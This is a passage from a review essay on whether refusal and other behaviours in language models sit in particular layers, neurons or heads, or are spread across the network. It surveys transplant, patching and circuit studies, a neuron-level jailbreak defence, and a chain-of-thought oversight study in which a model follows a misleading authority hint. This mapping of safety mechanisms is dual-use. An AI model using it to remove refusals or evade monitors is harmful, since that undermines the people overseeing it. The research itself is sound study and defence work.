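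Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six comparisons, but the margins were tiny. In the Qwen pair, they restored 7 refusals against 6 for the runner-up on TwinPrompt and 10 against 9 on AdvBench, and they tied with four other blocks on SGXSTest. In the Llama pair, they restored 2, 0 and 1 refusals, against 1, 0 and 0 for the runners-up. The team broke ties by counting safe answers that weren't refusals. The models also generate their answers with some randomness, so a rerun could easily change any one of these first places, though probably not all six. In the test with 100 requests, layers 8 to 11 came first again, with 13 refusals against 11 for layers 20 to 23. These layers probably matter a bit more than the others in the Qwen pair, but they don't contain the behaviour, since they restored only 13 refusals out of 100.

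### Blocks that depend on each other

In the Llama pair, copying the eight blocks one at a time restored 3 TwinPrompt refusals in total, while copying all eight together restored 21, so the blocks do not each hold an independent share of refusal. The largest gain in the greedy search came from its last step, which added layers 20 to 23 and raised the count from 12 to 21.

Adding a block can also lower refusal, as happened at some point in five of the six searches. In the Qwen pair, six blocks restored 24 TwinPrompt refusals, and adding the remaining one, layers 0 to 3, reduced this to 19. In the Llama pair, adding layers 20 to 23 halved the SGXSTest count from 8 to 4, although the same layers had greatly increased refusals on TwinPrompt. Even within the favoured block of the Qwen pair, layers 8 and 9 together restored fewer refusals than layer 8 alone on all three sets of requests.

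Which half of the network matters more also differs between the two pairs. In the Llama pair, the first half restored 18 refusals on TwinPrompt and 10 on AdvBench, and the second half restored none. In the Qwen pair, the second half did at least as well as the first on every set, and on the 100 requests it restored 44 refusals, compared with 24 for the first half. The second half starts at layer 14, so it doesn't include layers 8 to 11.

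Zong and colleagues conclude that safety is "both localized and interaction-sensitive". The evidence for localization is fairly good when MLPs are compared with attention. It is much weaker for particular layers, where it comes from only two pairs of similar size.

### Where the safety neurons are

*Tripwire* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks at a finer scale, that of individual neurons. It is a method for defending models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests. The method records the activation of every MLP neuron at the last token of 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary requests and 200 exam questions. It keeps the neurons that are more active on harmful requests than on ordinary ones, drops those that also respond strongly to exam questions, and ranks the rest by how well they separate harmful from ordinary requests.

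Almost none of the top 2,500 neurons are in the early layers. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, their number rises sharply around layers 8 to 14 and peaks in layers 12 to 16. In Qwen2.5 7B, most of them are in layers 15 to 21, which is later both by layer number and relative to the network's depth.

The defence detects harmful requests with a simple classifier that uses only these neurons, about 0.24% of the candidates in Qwen2.5 7B. When the classifier flags a request, the defence holds the same neurons at their usual level for harmful requests, which triggers the refusal the model has already learned. The average success rate of four kinds of attack fell from 43.0% to 1.1% in Llama 2, from 33.1% to 0.5% in Llama 3.1 and from 24.1% to 2.0% in Qwen2.5.

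That supports the practical side of the localist view. But it doesn't show that safety occupies only 2,500 neurons, because Zhao and colleagues chose that number. They report that activity on harmful and ordinary requests differs statistically in almost every neuron, so there was no natural cutoff. A monitor can work well using only some neurons that carry the signal reliably, even if thousands of others carry it too.

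### Attention or MLP?

Zhao and colleagues looked only at MLP neurons, so they couldn't have found safety in attention. Researchers who score attention heads find it there. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) reports that safety depends on a small subset of heads, and examines whether training could spread it over more of them. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares the output of attention heads with a direction shared by two kinds of refusal. The best-matching heads are late in the Llama and Qwen models, but in Gemma they are scattered from near the start to just past the middle.

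In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) let an optimizer choose from both attention heads and neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, it selected 3.03% of the heads and 0.79% of the neurons as the parts safety depends on. When the team allowed only neurons, 0.32% of them accounted for the model's safety about as well. When it allowed only heads, the optimizer selected 8.89% of them, and they accounted for safety clearly less well. This suggests that safety depends more on neurons than on heads, at least in this model.

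A search like this finds one set that works, but there may be others. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search several times on the same version of a model. Each run found a circuit of MLP neurons that could produce refusals by itself, but on average the circuits shared only 26% of their components. The team also found such circuits in three models before any safety training. These models refused 16% to 48% of harmful requests, while circuits with under 1% of their neurons refused all of them. However, a circuit that refused every request, harmful or not, would do equally well on this test. The localist view is compatible with safety training strengthening a mechanism instead of creating it. Several different circuits for the same behaviour are a bigger problem for that view, because a developer who monitors or protects one of them may miss the rest.

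Two groups find that both attention and MLPs contribute to refusal. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, describe attention heads in the early and middle layers that detect harmful words, MLP neurons that strengthen the signal, and later heads that turn it into a refusal. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, also describe a process that begins with attention, but they attribute most of the refusal to MLPs near the end of the network.

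The table gives depth as a layer's number divided by the last layer's number, so 0 is the first layer and 1 is the last.

| Study | Model | Relative depth | Component | Method | What "where" means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zong and colleagues | Qwen pair, 7B | 0.30–0.41 | MLP weights | Weight transplant | Weights that bring refusal back |
| Zong and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B pair | 0.26–0.35 | MLP weights | Weight transplant | Weights that bring refusal back |
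| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.39–0.52 (peak) | MLP neurons | Comparing activations | Neurons that separate harmful from ordinary requests |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.56–0.78 | MLP neurons | Comparing activations | Neurons that separate harmful from ordinary requests |
| *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis* | Llama, Qwen | 0.80–1.00 | Attention heads | Matching head outputs to a direction | Heads that write a shared refusal direction |
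| *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis* | Gemma | 0.12–0.60 | Attention heads | Matching head outputs to a direction | Heads that write a shared refusal direction |
| Yu and colleagues, *SafeSeek* | Llama 3.1 8B | A set of parts, no single depth | Heads and neurons | Learned selection | Parts on which safety depends |
| Chu and colleagues | Six models | Early and middle | Attention heads | Attention to the harmful word | Heads that detect harm |
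| Weng and colleagues | 18 model pairs | Early | Attention output | Probes | Harmfulness is readable |
| Weng and colleagues | 18 model pairs | 0.75–1.00 | MLP output | Change in the score of refusal words | Refusal is written |

Llama 3.1 8B alone has its safety a third of the way through the network or near the middle, depending on the study.

### The reply that the studies locate different stages

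Localists can answer that the last column of the table explains the rest. A model has to recognise that a request is harmful, decide to refuse, and write the refusal. If one study uses a probe that detects the first step and another uses an output measure that detects the last, they will name different layers and both be correct. Kompella and Mahajan describe such a sequence, with the decision in the middle and the writing at the end.

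Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, show how it can happen, though for following instructions and not for refusal. In their main example, a Llama base model and its instruction-tuned version receive a request to answer in capital letters. The team first finds a direction in the tuned model's residual stream, the average difference between prompts with the instruction and the same prompts without it. F(M, x) is how closely model M's activations on input x match this direction at one chosen layer, the anchor. For each component c, which is an attention head or a single neuron, they copy the weights of c from the tuned model into the base model and compute

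E(c) = average over x of [F(base with c, x) − F(base, x)] / [F(tuned, x) − F(base, x)].

This is the share of the gap between the two models that c's weights close. The team then repeats the measurement with c's activations instead of its weights.

Copying weights points mainly to MLP neurons in the shallow layers, while copying activations points mainly to attention heads in the middle layers. The tuned model does much worse without a few of the middle heads, but putting those heads into the base model recovers little of the ability. Removing the shallow neurons also makes the tuned model much worse, and putting them into the base model does recover much of the ability. Sun and colleagues conclude that the shallow neurons are the source of the signal, the middle heads aggregate it and pass it on, and later neurons turn it into output.

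Some of this structure comes from the method. The team counts a component as part of execution if it matters after the anchor layer, so the choice of anchor determines where that stage begins. To show that the source neurons feed the middle heads, the team traces back from the top 20 heads. On average, about 35% of the neurons reached this way are also on the weight-copying list. But both rankings favour neurons whose weights changed a lot in training, so they would overlap somewhat even if the source neurons did not feed the middle heads.

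For refusal itself, Weng and colleagues compare 18 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They take the residual stream h at some point in the network and calculate the score z that the output layer would give each word if it read h directly. The evidence for refusal is then

R(h) = log Σ exp z(refusal words) − log Σ exp z(compliance words).

The amount of refusal a component writes is the change in R when it adds its output. The team averages this change over harmful requests and subtracts the average over harmless ones.

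In every model, probes detected harmfulness better from attention outputs than from MLP outputs, especially in early layers. The base models already showed this pattern, and the probes didn't get systematically better after training. But writing by the MLPs increased in all 18 pairs, and the median share of positive MLP writing in the last quarter of the network rose from 23% to 64%. Training seems to have taught these models how to respond to harmful requests they could already recognize.

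A measure that uses the output layer could favour late layers, since they prepare the residual stream for that layer. This bias can't explain the whole result, because the same measure gives only 23% in the base models. However, the main comparison uses different prompt formats for the base and tuned models. When the team gave both models the same input in six pairs, MLP writing was still stronger after training, but its distribution over the layers varied between models. The late location is therefore less certain than the role of the MLPs.

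If these are stages of one process, changing an early one should affect the later ones. Chu and colleagues tested this by swapping the output of the detection heads between harmful and harmless versions of a request. In five of six models, inserting the harmless output into the harmful run closed 20% to 35% of the gap between the two runs in what the refusal heads wrote, and inserting the harmful output into the harmless run closed 39% to 71%. In Llama 3 the figures were 0.7% and 18%, so its signal may mostly take another route. Weng and colleagues changed early attention, which shifted the refusal score at the end of the network. Resetting the later MLP outputs to their original values removed much of the shift, and resetting the later attention outputs removed much less.

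These experiments make a sequence of stages plausible in most of the models. They don't yet reconcile the different locations in the table, because one could explain any set of locations by positing enough stages. The reply must include a prediction that could prove false, and the obvious one is that two methods looking for the same stage in the same model will find it in the same place.

Studies may disagree about which components produce refusal. Chu and colleagues attribute it to attention heads, whereas Weng and colleagues find that MLPs contribute more to it than attention does in all 18 tuned models. Both could be right, because in the tuned models the attention layers that lower the refusal score slightly outweigh those that raise it. Individual heads could therefore contribute strongly to refusal even though attention as a whole adds nothing to it.

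The conflicting findings about what safety training changes are harder to reconcile. If safety training mainly strengthens late MLPs, then transplanting late MLPs should restore refusal. In the Llama pair of Zong and colleagues, the MLPs of the last four layers did not restore refusal on their own. In all three greedy searches, adding the last four layers never increased the number of refusals, even though at least five other blocks were already in place. This counts against the localist objection that these layers have no effect until the earlier stages are in place. Perhaps the unsafe Llama model could already write refusals and only lacked the step that triggers them.

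Running both kinds of measurement on the same pair of models would settle this. Sun and colleagues did so for instruction following, and Zong and colleagues plan to add activation methods to their transplants. Anyone who thinks safety behaviour is localised should be willing to predict the result in advance. If late MLPs write the refusal both in the safe model and in the unsafe model after it receives the safe model's middle layers, the two maps describe different stages. If the transplant restores refusals but the late MLPs write no more than before, at least one of the maps is wrong.

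## The case that the computation is spread across the model

People who hold the distributed view expect the reported locations to conflict. They think most behaviours come from many components that each contribute a little, that several of these can substitute for one another, and that a sharp peak in one layer reflects the test more than the model. On this view, Zong and colleagues restored few refusals even when they transplanted the best four layers because refusal depends on more than four layers.

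The claim that a computation is spread across the model can mean three different things, and people often cite evidence for one as evidence for another. Participation means that many parts contribute to a behaviour, so removing any of them weakens it. Redundancy means that parts can replace one another, so removing one has little effect but removing several has a large effect. Sharing means that one part serves many behaviours, so removing it damages all of them. A model could have any of these without the others. For example, many parts could contribute to a behaviour with none able to replace another, or a behaviour could depend on only two parts, either of which is enough.

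Evidence that behaviours share components is the least relevant to where they are computed. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* studies two kinds of refusal, declining a harmful request and declining a question the model can't answer. In all three models, removing the five attention heads that best match the direction common to both kinds weakened that direction more than removing random heads did. This result fits the localist view equally well, because a shared component can sit in a single layer. But it casts doubt on names like "safety head", since the same head may also help the model decline questions it can't answer.

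*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) tested whether the relevant weights in a short run of neighbouring layers matter as much to a behaviour as the relevant weights in the whole network. For refusal, the behaviour most in dispute, they did, and the important layers were somewhere between the middle third and the upper half of the network. The weights for writing harmful responses were spread across a much broader part of the model. The comparison is a bit uneven because the two searches chose their weights by different methods, and writing a whole answer plausibly uses more of a model than declining to write one.

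### Why removing one part at a time can mislead

Suppose two attention heads, A and B, each write either 0 or 1, and the model answers correctly if at least one of them writes 1:

y = max(a, b).

Suppose two heads write the values a and b, and the output y is 1 if either value is 1. On a typical input, both values are 1. Setting only a or only b to 0 leaves y at 1, while setting both to 0 makes y 0. Removing heads one at a time therefore gives each an importance of zero, although the behaviour depends entirely on the pair.

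The reverse experiment gives the opposite result. On an input where both heads write 0, copying in either a = 1 or b = 1 from another run raises y from 0 to 1, so each head alone seems to account for the whole behaviour.

A backup that stays inactive until it is needed is harder to find. Suppose B now writes 1 only when A doesn't. In the intact model, B writes nothing, so removing it changes nothing. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that a component's activation, gradient and single-removal effect in the intact model can all fail to distinguish such a backup from a component that does nothing. They instead remove A first and measure how much the effect of removing B grows. In this example, it grows from 0 to 1.

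### Compensation in real models

The best-known case comes from GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary", and three attention heads called name movers copy that name to the output. When Gong and colleagues remove all three, the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one falls only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits (logits are the scores that the model turns into probabilities). The direct contribution of eight backup heads roughly triples, from 0.57 to 1.68. The damage from removing the name movers and the backups together is 1.9 times the sum of the damage from removing each group separately.

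McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation in a much larger model, with 7 billion parameters, on 1,209 factual prompts. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The first is how much the layer's own output raises the score of the word the model predicts. The second is how far that score falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on a different prompt. Without compensation, the second should be at least as large as the first, because the replacement removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers it was smaller, because later layers had changed their outputs. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score.

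Earlier researchers suspected that this compensation came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages it to develop backups. McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. In some of their examples, the compensation is fairly local: one later attention layer contributes more, the MLPs shift somewhat, and the other attention layers barely change.

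*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the work to single heads and to text typical of pretraining. Self-repair, as researchers now call this, appeared across many later layers of several models, but its size varied from head to head. A small ablation effect may therefore mean only that other components made up for the loss. A large effect can also mislead, as it did with the finches.

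It is less clear how common real backups are. In GPT-2 Small, Gong and colleagues' method has a 0.94 chance of ranking a known backup head above a non-backup head, compared with 0.60 for removing heads one at a time. They also tested the method on twelve cases covering other mechanisms, comparing its rankings with a direct measure of how much each head repairs. The correlation was positive in eleven cases but averaged only 0.12.

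### Backups or released brakes

A model can also compensate for an ablation without a backup component, by suppressing its own prediction less. McGrath and colleagues noticed that late MLPs often lower the score of the word that the model is about to predict, and lower it less after an ablation. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, where two heads that normally lower the score of the correct name account for 39% of the self-repair after the name movers are removed.

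Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is what self-repair generally is. They gave four models pairs of true and false statements and asked for a verdict on each. In every model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. They then varied the signal in the core gradually. A dose λ of 1 is the normal signal, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 substitutes the signal from the opposite statement. The contribution of a later component r followed a straight line,

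E(λ) = own + γλ,

where own is the part that doesn't depend on the core and γ is the slope. A backup that switches on only when the core fails would instead give a flat stretch followed by a jump. Of the 81 later components that the core could influence, 68 had a reliable slope. In 52 of them it was negative, so they contributed more as the core's signal weakened. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the doses in between fairly well.

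If Ahmad and colleagues are right, self-repair is weaker evidence of redundancy than it seemed, because a component that stops opposing an answer isn't a backup for the components that produce it. But a negative slope is also consistent with a component that already supports the answer and starts to support it more. With γ = −1 and own = 0, a component's contribution goes from −1 in the intact model to 0 when the signal disappears, so it stops opposing the answer. With own = 2, its contribution goes from 1 to 2, so its support increases. The components that Ahmad and colleagues plot for their true-or-false task do oppose the verdict in the intact model. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads they could test have negative slopes, but the backup heads as a group already contributed 0.57 in the right direction before any removal, so they look more like components that increase their support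 than ones that stop opposing the answer.

Components also oppose one another when nobody intervenes on the model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that layers in five of seven model families partly reverse what the previous layer wrote, mostly in the first two thirds of the network. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2. Chance does not explain this, because two random directions in a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.016 of zero. But the effect is modest, since at −0.2 only 4% of the squared length of a layer's output goes towards reversing the previous layer's output.

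A layer adjusts its correction to the strength of the previous layer's output, so a feature that looks prominent in layer 12's output may be weaker after layer 13. This supports the idea that a sharp peak can be misleading. It doesn't show that computation is spread across the whole model, because layers further apart rarely counteract one another.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) tested directly for redundancy. It identified a circuit for animacy (roughly, whether something is alive) in each of four models, removed the circuit, and repeated the search on what was left. The new search found almost nothing that could do the same job, though the paper acknowledges that it could have missed a backup made of many weak connections. The repeated searches in *SafeEvo* did find alternative circuits for refusal, so redundancy may depend on the behaviour, or on how much effort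 goes into finding a working circuit.

### Two nearly identical tasks, two different answers

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) provides a good test because it applies one method to two closely matched tasks. A method that always found a compact location, or never found one, would be of little use in this dispute.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model with 28 layers, to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. A state has a visible part with four possible values and a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. The two tasks are based on groups with eight elements, the quaternion group Q8 and the dihedral group D8, and differ only in the rule for the hidden bit. For example, making one of the moves twice returns to the starting state in D8, but in Q8 it takes four.

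To see what the model computes from, Shih and colleagues edit the activations at layer 12, at the token where the model has just written the current hidden bit. The edit makes the activations represent the opposite bit and leaves the text alone. Let s be the original state, s̃ the edited one, m the next move and h(·) the hidden bit of a state. If the model predicts the next hidden bit as ĥ, the effect of the edit is its counterfactual update selectivity,

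CUS = P(ĥ = h(m·s̃)) − P(ĥ = h(m·s)),

which they calculate only on cases where the two possible answers differ. A value of 1 means that the model always continues from the edited state, and −1 means that it always continues from the original.

The team then removes components one at a time while keeping the edit in place. The share of the effect that component c carries is

κ(c) = (CUS − CUS without c) / CUS.

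The team tried 38 candidates in layers 12 to 27. Some were attention edges, routes by which attention in one layer carries information from one token position to another. The others were groups of the small weight matrices it had added for fine-tuning.

In Q8, a single attention edge in layer 22 carried 94% of the effect. It runs from the token for the current hidden bit to the position where the model predicts the next one. Removing it lowered CUS from 0.595 to 0.035, and restoring it brought the effect back. No other candidate carried more than 15%. The same edge stood out in a second sample of cases.

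The same edge was also the strongest candidate in D8, but it carried only 24%. Shih and colleagues therefore chose four edges, in layers 19, 22, 23 and 25, and fixed the choice before testing it on new data. Together the four edges carried an average of 68.7% over ten samples of cases. Two of those samples had helped to select the edges, but the average over the other eight was almost the same. The four edges also carried a larger share than 99.6% of random sets of four.

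The layer-23 edge, one of the D8 edges, behaves much like a head in the toy example. Removing it alone lowers CUS by only 0.07, but removing it after the other three edges lowers CUS by a further 0.26. An experimenter who tested the edges one at a time would have ranked it last of the four.

The contrast shows that this method can find either a localized or a distributed computation. It is weaker evidence about what makes a computation spread out. The team fine-tuned separate models for the two tasks, so the difference could come partly from the training runs rather than entirely from the rules, and they didn't try to locate the route in their second model family, Mistral. The D8 result also doesn't clearly support the distributed view, because a localist could reasonably call four edges in the later part of the network localized, though nearly a third of the effect remains unexplained.

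### A misleading hint with no compact location

Some searches find no location. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a false hint that a Stanford professor favoured a wrong answer. The model switched to that answer on 48 questions that it answered correctly without the hint. The team wanted to find where in the network the hint has this effect.

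They patched activations from the run without the hint into the run with it and measured how much of the original preference came back:

R = (m_patched − m_hinted) / (m_clean − m_hinted).

Here m is the score of the correct answer minus that of the hinted one, and the team limited R to values between 0 and 1. They compared average restoration between questions where the hint had changed the answer and questions where it hadn't. A place that carries the hint's influence should show more restoration in the first group.

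Seven tests failed to establish a specific place where the model computes the behaviour. They covered matched comparison questions, the position of the answer, the point after the model's reasoning, and layers chosen on separate data. Another test scanned six layers and the last 24 token positions of the input. Only this scan showed more restoration when the answer had changed, and the difference reversed both when the team patched the selected places together and when it checked them on cases not used to select them.

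Li and colleagues suggest either that deference to authority may be distributed and dependent on context, so that no single place carries it, or that their methods may be too weak to find the place. Redundancy is one way the deference could be distributed. If two routes carry the hint and either is enough on its own, cleaning up only one of them restores nothing.

The second explanation is at least as plausible. The scan left out most layers. The measure is also unreliable when a hint barely changes the model's preference, because the denominator is close to zero and a trivial shift can count as complete restoration. This would tend to happen more often on the comparison questions and could hide a real difference. The result is therefore only weak evidence for the distributed view. Showing that restoration increases steadily as more places are patched would be much better evidence than failing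 to find one place that works.

### Several refusal directions in one layer

Arditi and colleagues' single refusal direction was an early success for the localists, so evidence for more than one direction can look like a point for the other side. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for whole regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. They describe such a region as a cone:

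C = {λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and not all zero}.

The b's are perpendicular directions found by optimization. The λ's can't be negative, because reversing a direction would work against refusal. The optimization found cones with up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, and larger Qwen models seemed to support more dimensions than smaller ones.

Perpendicular directions are not always independent, because later layers can mix them. In one test, removing one of two perpendicular directions also weakened the other in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore set a stricter condition, representational independence, which requires that removing either direction leave the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. They still found several directions that affected refusal and nearly met this condition. In Gemma 2 2B, intervening on more of these directions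 at once had a larger effect, which suggests that they capture different parts of the mechanism.

None of this shows that refusal is spread over layers. A cone describes directions within one vector, the residual stream, and the team optimized its directions using a single chosen layer for each model. One MLP could write all five dimensions, or twenty layers could each write a little along the single direction of a one-dimensional cone. The number of dimensions also differs from the number of connections involved in Shih and colleagues' D8 model, where the hidden bit occupies only two dimensions at the edited site but the route that uses it runs through at least four edges.

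Wollschläger and colleagues also combined simple refusal directions from different layers, each of them the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests. This added nothing, most likely because the directions are largely the same signal, which the residual stream carries from one layer to the next. Finding out how many layers produce that signal would require measuring what each layer writes along those directions.

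## The case that location depends on the measuring method

To measure what each layer writes along a refusal direction, a researcher has to choose the direction, the token position and a baseline for comparison. Other choices might put the peak in another layer. Localists and defenders of the distributed view tend to treat this as a problem that better experiments will remove. People who hold the third view think it is permanent, because a location is a fact about a model together with a way of measuring it. Everest is the tallest mountain measured from sea level, but Mauna Kea in Hawaii is taller measured from base to summit. Similarly, the claim "Refusal happens in layer 12" is incomplete unless it names the measuring method.

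One can write this as

L = f(M, q),

where M is the model, L is the reported location, and q is the whole procedure: the site, the token position, the units, the intervention, the baseline and the score. A different q can give a different L for the same M. But if f gives the same L for nearly every sensible q, leaving out the method does little harm. So localists could accept the equation and still disagree about how much q matters in practice.

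### Starting from the measurement

Hu and colleagues start their logic for interpretability research from this dependence on measurement. They point out that activation patching can give different results depending on how the researcher corrupts the input and which score the researcher uses. Some tools for visualizing what an image network responds to also produce convincing pictures that have little to do with its computation. They therefore count the choice of measurement as part of the evidence for any interpretation.

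They then ask researchers to treat the unit of explanation (a neuron, a feature, a circuit) as a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, neuroscientists could still decode what a task required after excluding the neurons selective for it. A search for selective neurons would have missed that information. Researchers should therefore test neighbouring levels too, checking whether the wider population can do without a selective neuron, or whether a few neurons are enough to produce a pattern found across a population.

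The next three principles are to check that the model uses the information, to work out what a component does as well as whether it matters, and to find how the components depend on one another. The last is to repeat the analysis under other conditions and see what stays the same. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model size while the components carrying it out changed. In such cases, it is better to make claims about the algorithm than about the components. However, their paper reports no new experiments, so the strength of its argument depends on how often results change with the method.

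### Why there may be no unique set of units

The main argument for expecting location to depend on the method is that the usual standards of interpretability don't single out one description of a model. To locate a behaviour, a researcher divides the model into units, then accepts a set of units that meets some standard, such as accurate reconstruction for a dictionary or faithfulness for a circuit. If several sets meet the standard, it can't be used to choose between them. If those sets also lie in different places, the reported location depends on which one the method happened to return. The argument therefore needs evidence that several sets do meet the standard and that they lie in different places.

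In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested the first condition for dictionaries. Canonical units would be unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into simpler units). They used eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, and two dictionaries from Gemma Scope.

One way to test whether a dictionary is complete is to add features to it from a larger dictionary. The reconstruction improves if the smaller dictionary lacked the information in those features, and gets worse if it already had that information, because the reconstruction then includes it twice. Many of the larger dictionary's features were new. For instance, the dictionary with 1,536 features has one for the phrase "make sure", and the one with 768 has nothing close to it.

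Training a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of a large dictionary tests whether the dictionary's features are atomic. In one such test, a feature for Albert Einstein split into features for science, famous people and Germany, among others. The sparsity rule probably encourages such compound features. Six features are enough to represent three colours and three shapes, but every coloured shape then activates two of them. In a dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, every coloured shape activates only one, so training favours that dictionary.

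Widening a dictionary therefore fills gaps but also adds compounds, and Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives canonical units. Their evidence is experimental and covers two models and one family of training methods. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so much of what the large dictionary learned doesn't reduce to the simpler features they found. Leask and colleagues are also unsure whether canonical units exist, and another method might find them if they do.

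Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, could search more thoroughly because they trained tiny MLPs on Boolean functions (true-or-false inputs and outputs). They enumerated every candidate explanation. When they looked for a circuit first and then interpreted it, they found several circuits that reproduced the behaviour, and several interpretations of a single circuit. When they started with an algorithm and looked for it in the network, several algorithms fitted. A single algorithm also fitted different subspaces of the same network, the finding most relevant to location.

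These experiments show by counterexample that the usual standards don't guarantee a unique explanation, but they don't establish how often more than one explanation meets those standards in a language model, or how many would remain if researchers required several kinds of evidence at once.

In the toy model y = max(a, b), either head can be enough on its own, so if head A is in layer 5 and head B is in layer 9, a search for the smallest working circuit could report either layer. But different units can also be in the same layer. All eight GPT-2 dictionaries describe layer 8, so the layer is the same whether they represent Einstein as one feature or four. The results of Leask and colleagues are therefore a much bigger problem for claims about particular features than for claims about layers.

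### Many circuits for one copying task

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether different circuits mean different computations in real language models. They used five models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt consists of five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and the first five words again, after which the model should copy the target. This rule is the same in every condition, but the words come from one of four bands of frequency in the training data or from a control mixture of all four.

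The team treated each model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs and whose edges carry one component's output to another's input. The ACDC algorithm removes an edge if replacing the value it carries with the one from a scrambled prompt hardly changes the model's output. The team ran three searches per condition, each with fresh examples, which produced 75 circuits.

They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of edges in both by the number in either:

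J(C₁, C₂) = |C₁ ∩ C₂| / |C₁ ∪ C₂|.

In the largest model, circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.37, barely less than the 0.39 for circuits from the same band. Most of the difference between circuits therefore came from repeating the search with new examples, and very little came from how common the words were. Without the same-band comparison, the 0.37 would look like strong specialization.

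The circuits also worked almost as well on other bands as on their own, losing an average of two or three percentage points of accuracy. In the largest model, however, circuits for rarer words scored 92% on more common words, while circuits for more common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. This is probably because the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges of the others.

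For a more detailed test, Makou and colleagues started with a core of edges that appeared in all five conditions, then added the edges specific to one condition. Their transfer efficiency is

TE = average gain in accuracy on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own condition.

The share of the accuracy gain that transferred to other conditions ranged from 81% in the smallest model to 97% in the largest, where the added edges raised accuracy by 0.76 on their own condition and 0.73 on the others. These percentages may overstate how interchangeable the band-specific edges are. In every model, the gain on the edges' own condition matches the whole gap between the core and the complete circuit to two decimal places. This suggests that the added edges included some that several conditions share, which should transfer well. This problem doesn't affect the small loss found when complete circuits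 are tested on other bands.

The core alone recovered 71% of the complete circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Larger models probably have more routes that can replace one another, so fewer edges turn up in every search. In all four models above 70 million parameters, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the core and the complete circuit.

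In another test, the team copied the residual stream at the final position from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band.

A control experiment by Makou and colleagues shows that these tests can detect a large difference in mechanism, but not that they would detect a subtle one. The researchers trained small transformers in which a cue at the start of the prompt determines whether the model copies or answers from a memorized table. Ablations confirmed that in six of these models, copying depended on attention and table lookup on MLPs. In those six, edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

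Copying in these models still has a stable location, but only at a coarser level than single edges. The usual mechanism combines heads that attend to the previous token with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copy what came next. In the largest model, all 25 heads that attended from the final position to the answer belonged to the core. The claim that these heads do the copying would probably still hold after a new search, but a claim about one of the less stable edges probably wouldn't.

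A coarser description can also hide mistakes. When the team kept every outgoing connection of the core's components, rather than only the edges ACDC had selected, the core's accuracy in the largest model rose by 85 percentage points. Researchers who scored it that way would have mistaken an incomplete circuit for a nearly complete one.

Makou and colleagues also found different circuits with similar function in a second task, subject-verb agreement. They changed the input words and repeated the search, but didn't compare sites or dictionaries. Circuits built from dictionary features might be either more stable or less stable than the ones they found.

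### Neurons as ready-made units

Localists have a good answer to much of this, which is to use neurons as the units. Researchers have to build dictionaries and prune circuits, but neurons are already in the network and are the same for every team. If neurons are good units, nobody has to choose a dictionary's width or seed.

Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, makes this case at length. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find a well-known example of superposition, an image network that seemed to spread a car feature over unrelated dog neurons. The essay calls that interpretation mistaken because no later neuron reads the combination. It estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job.

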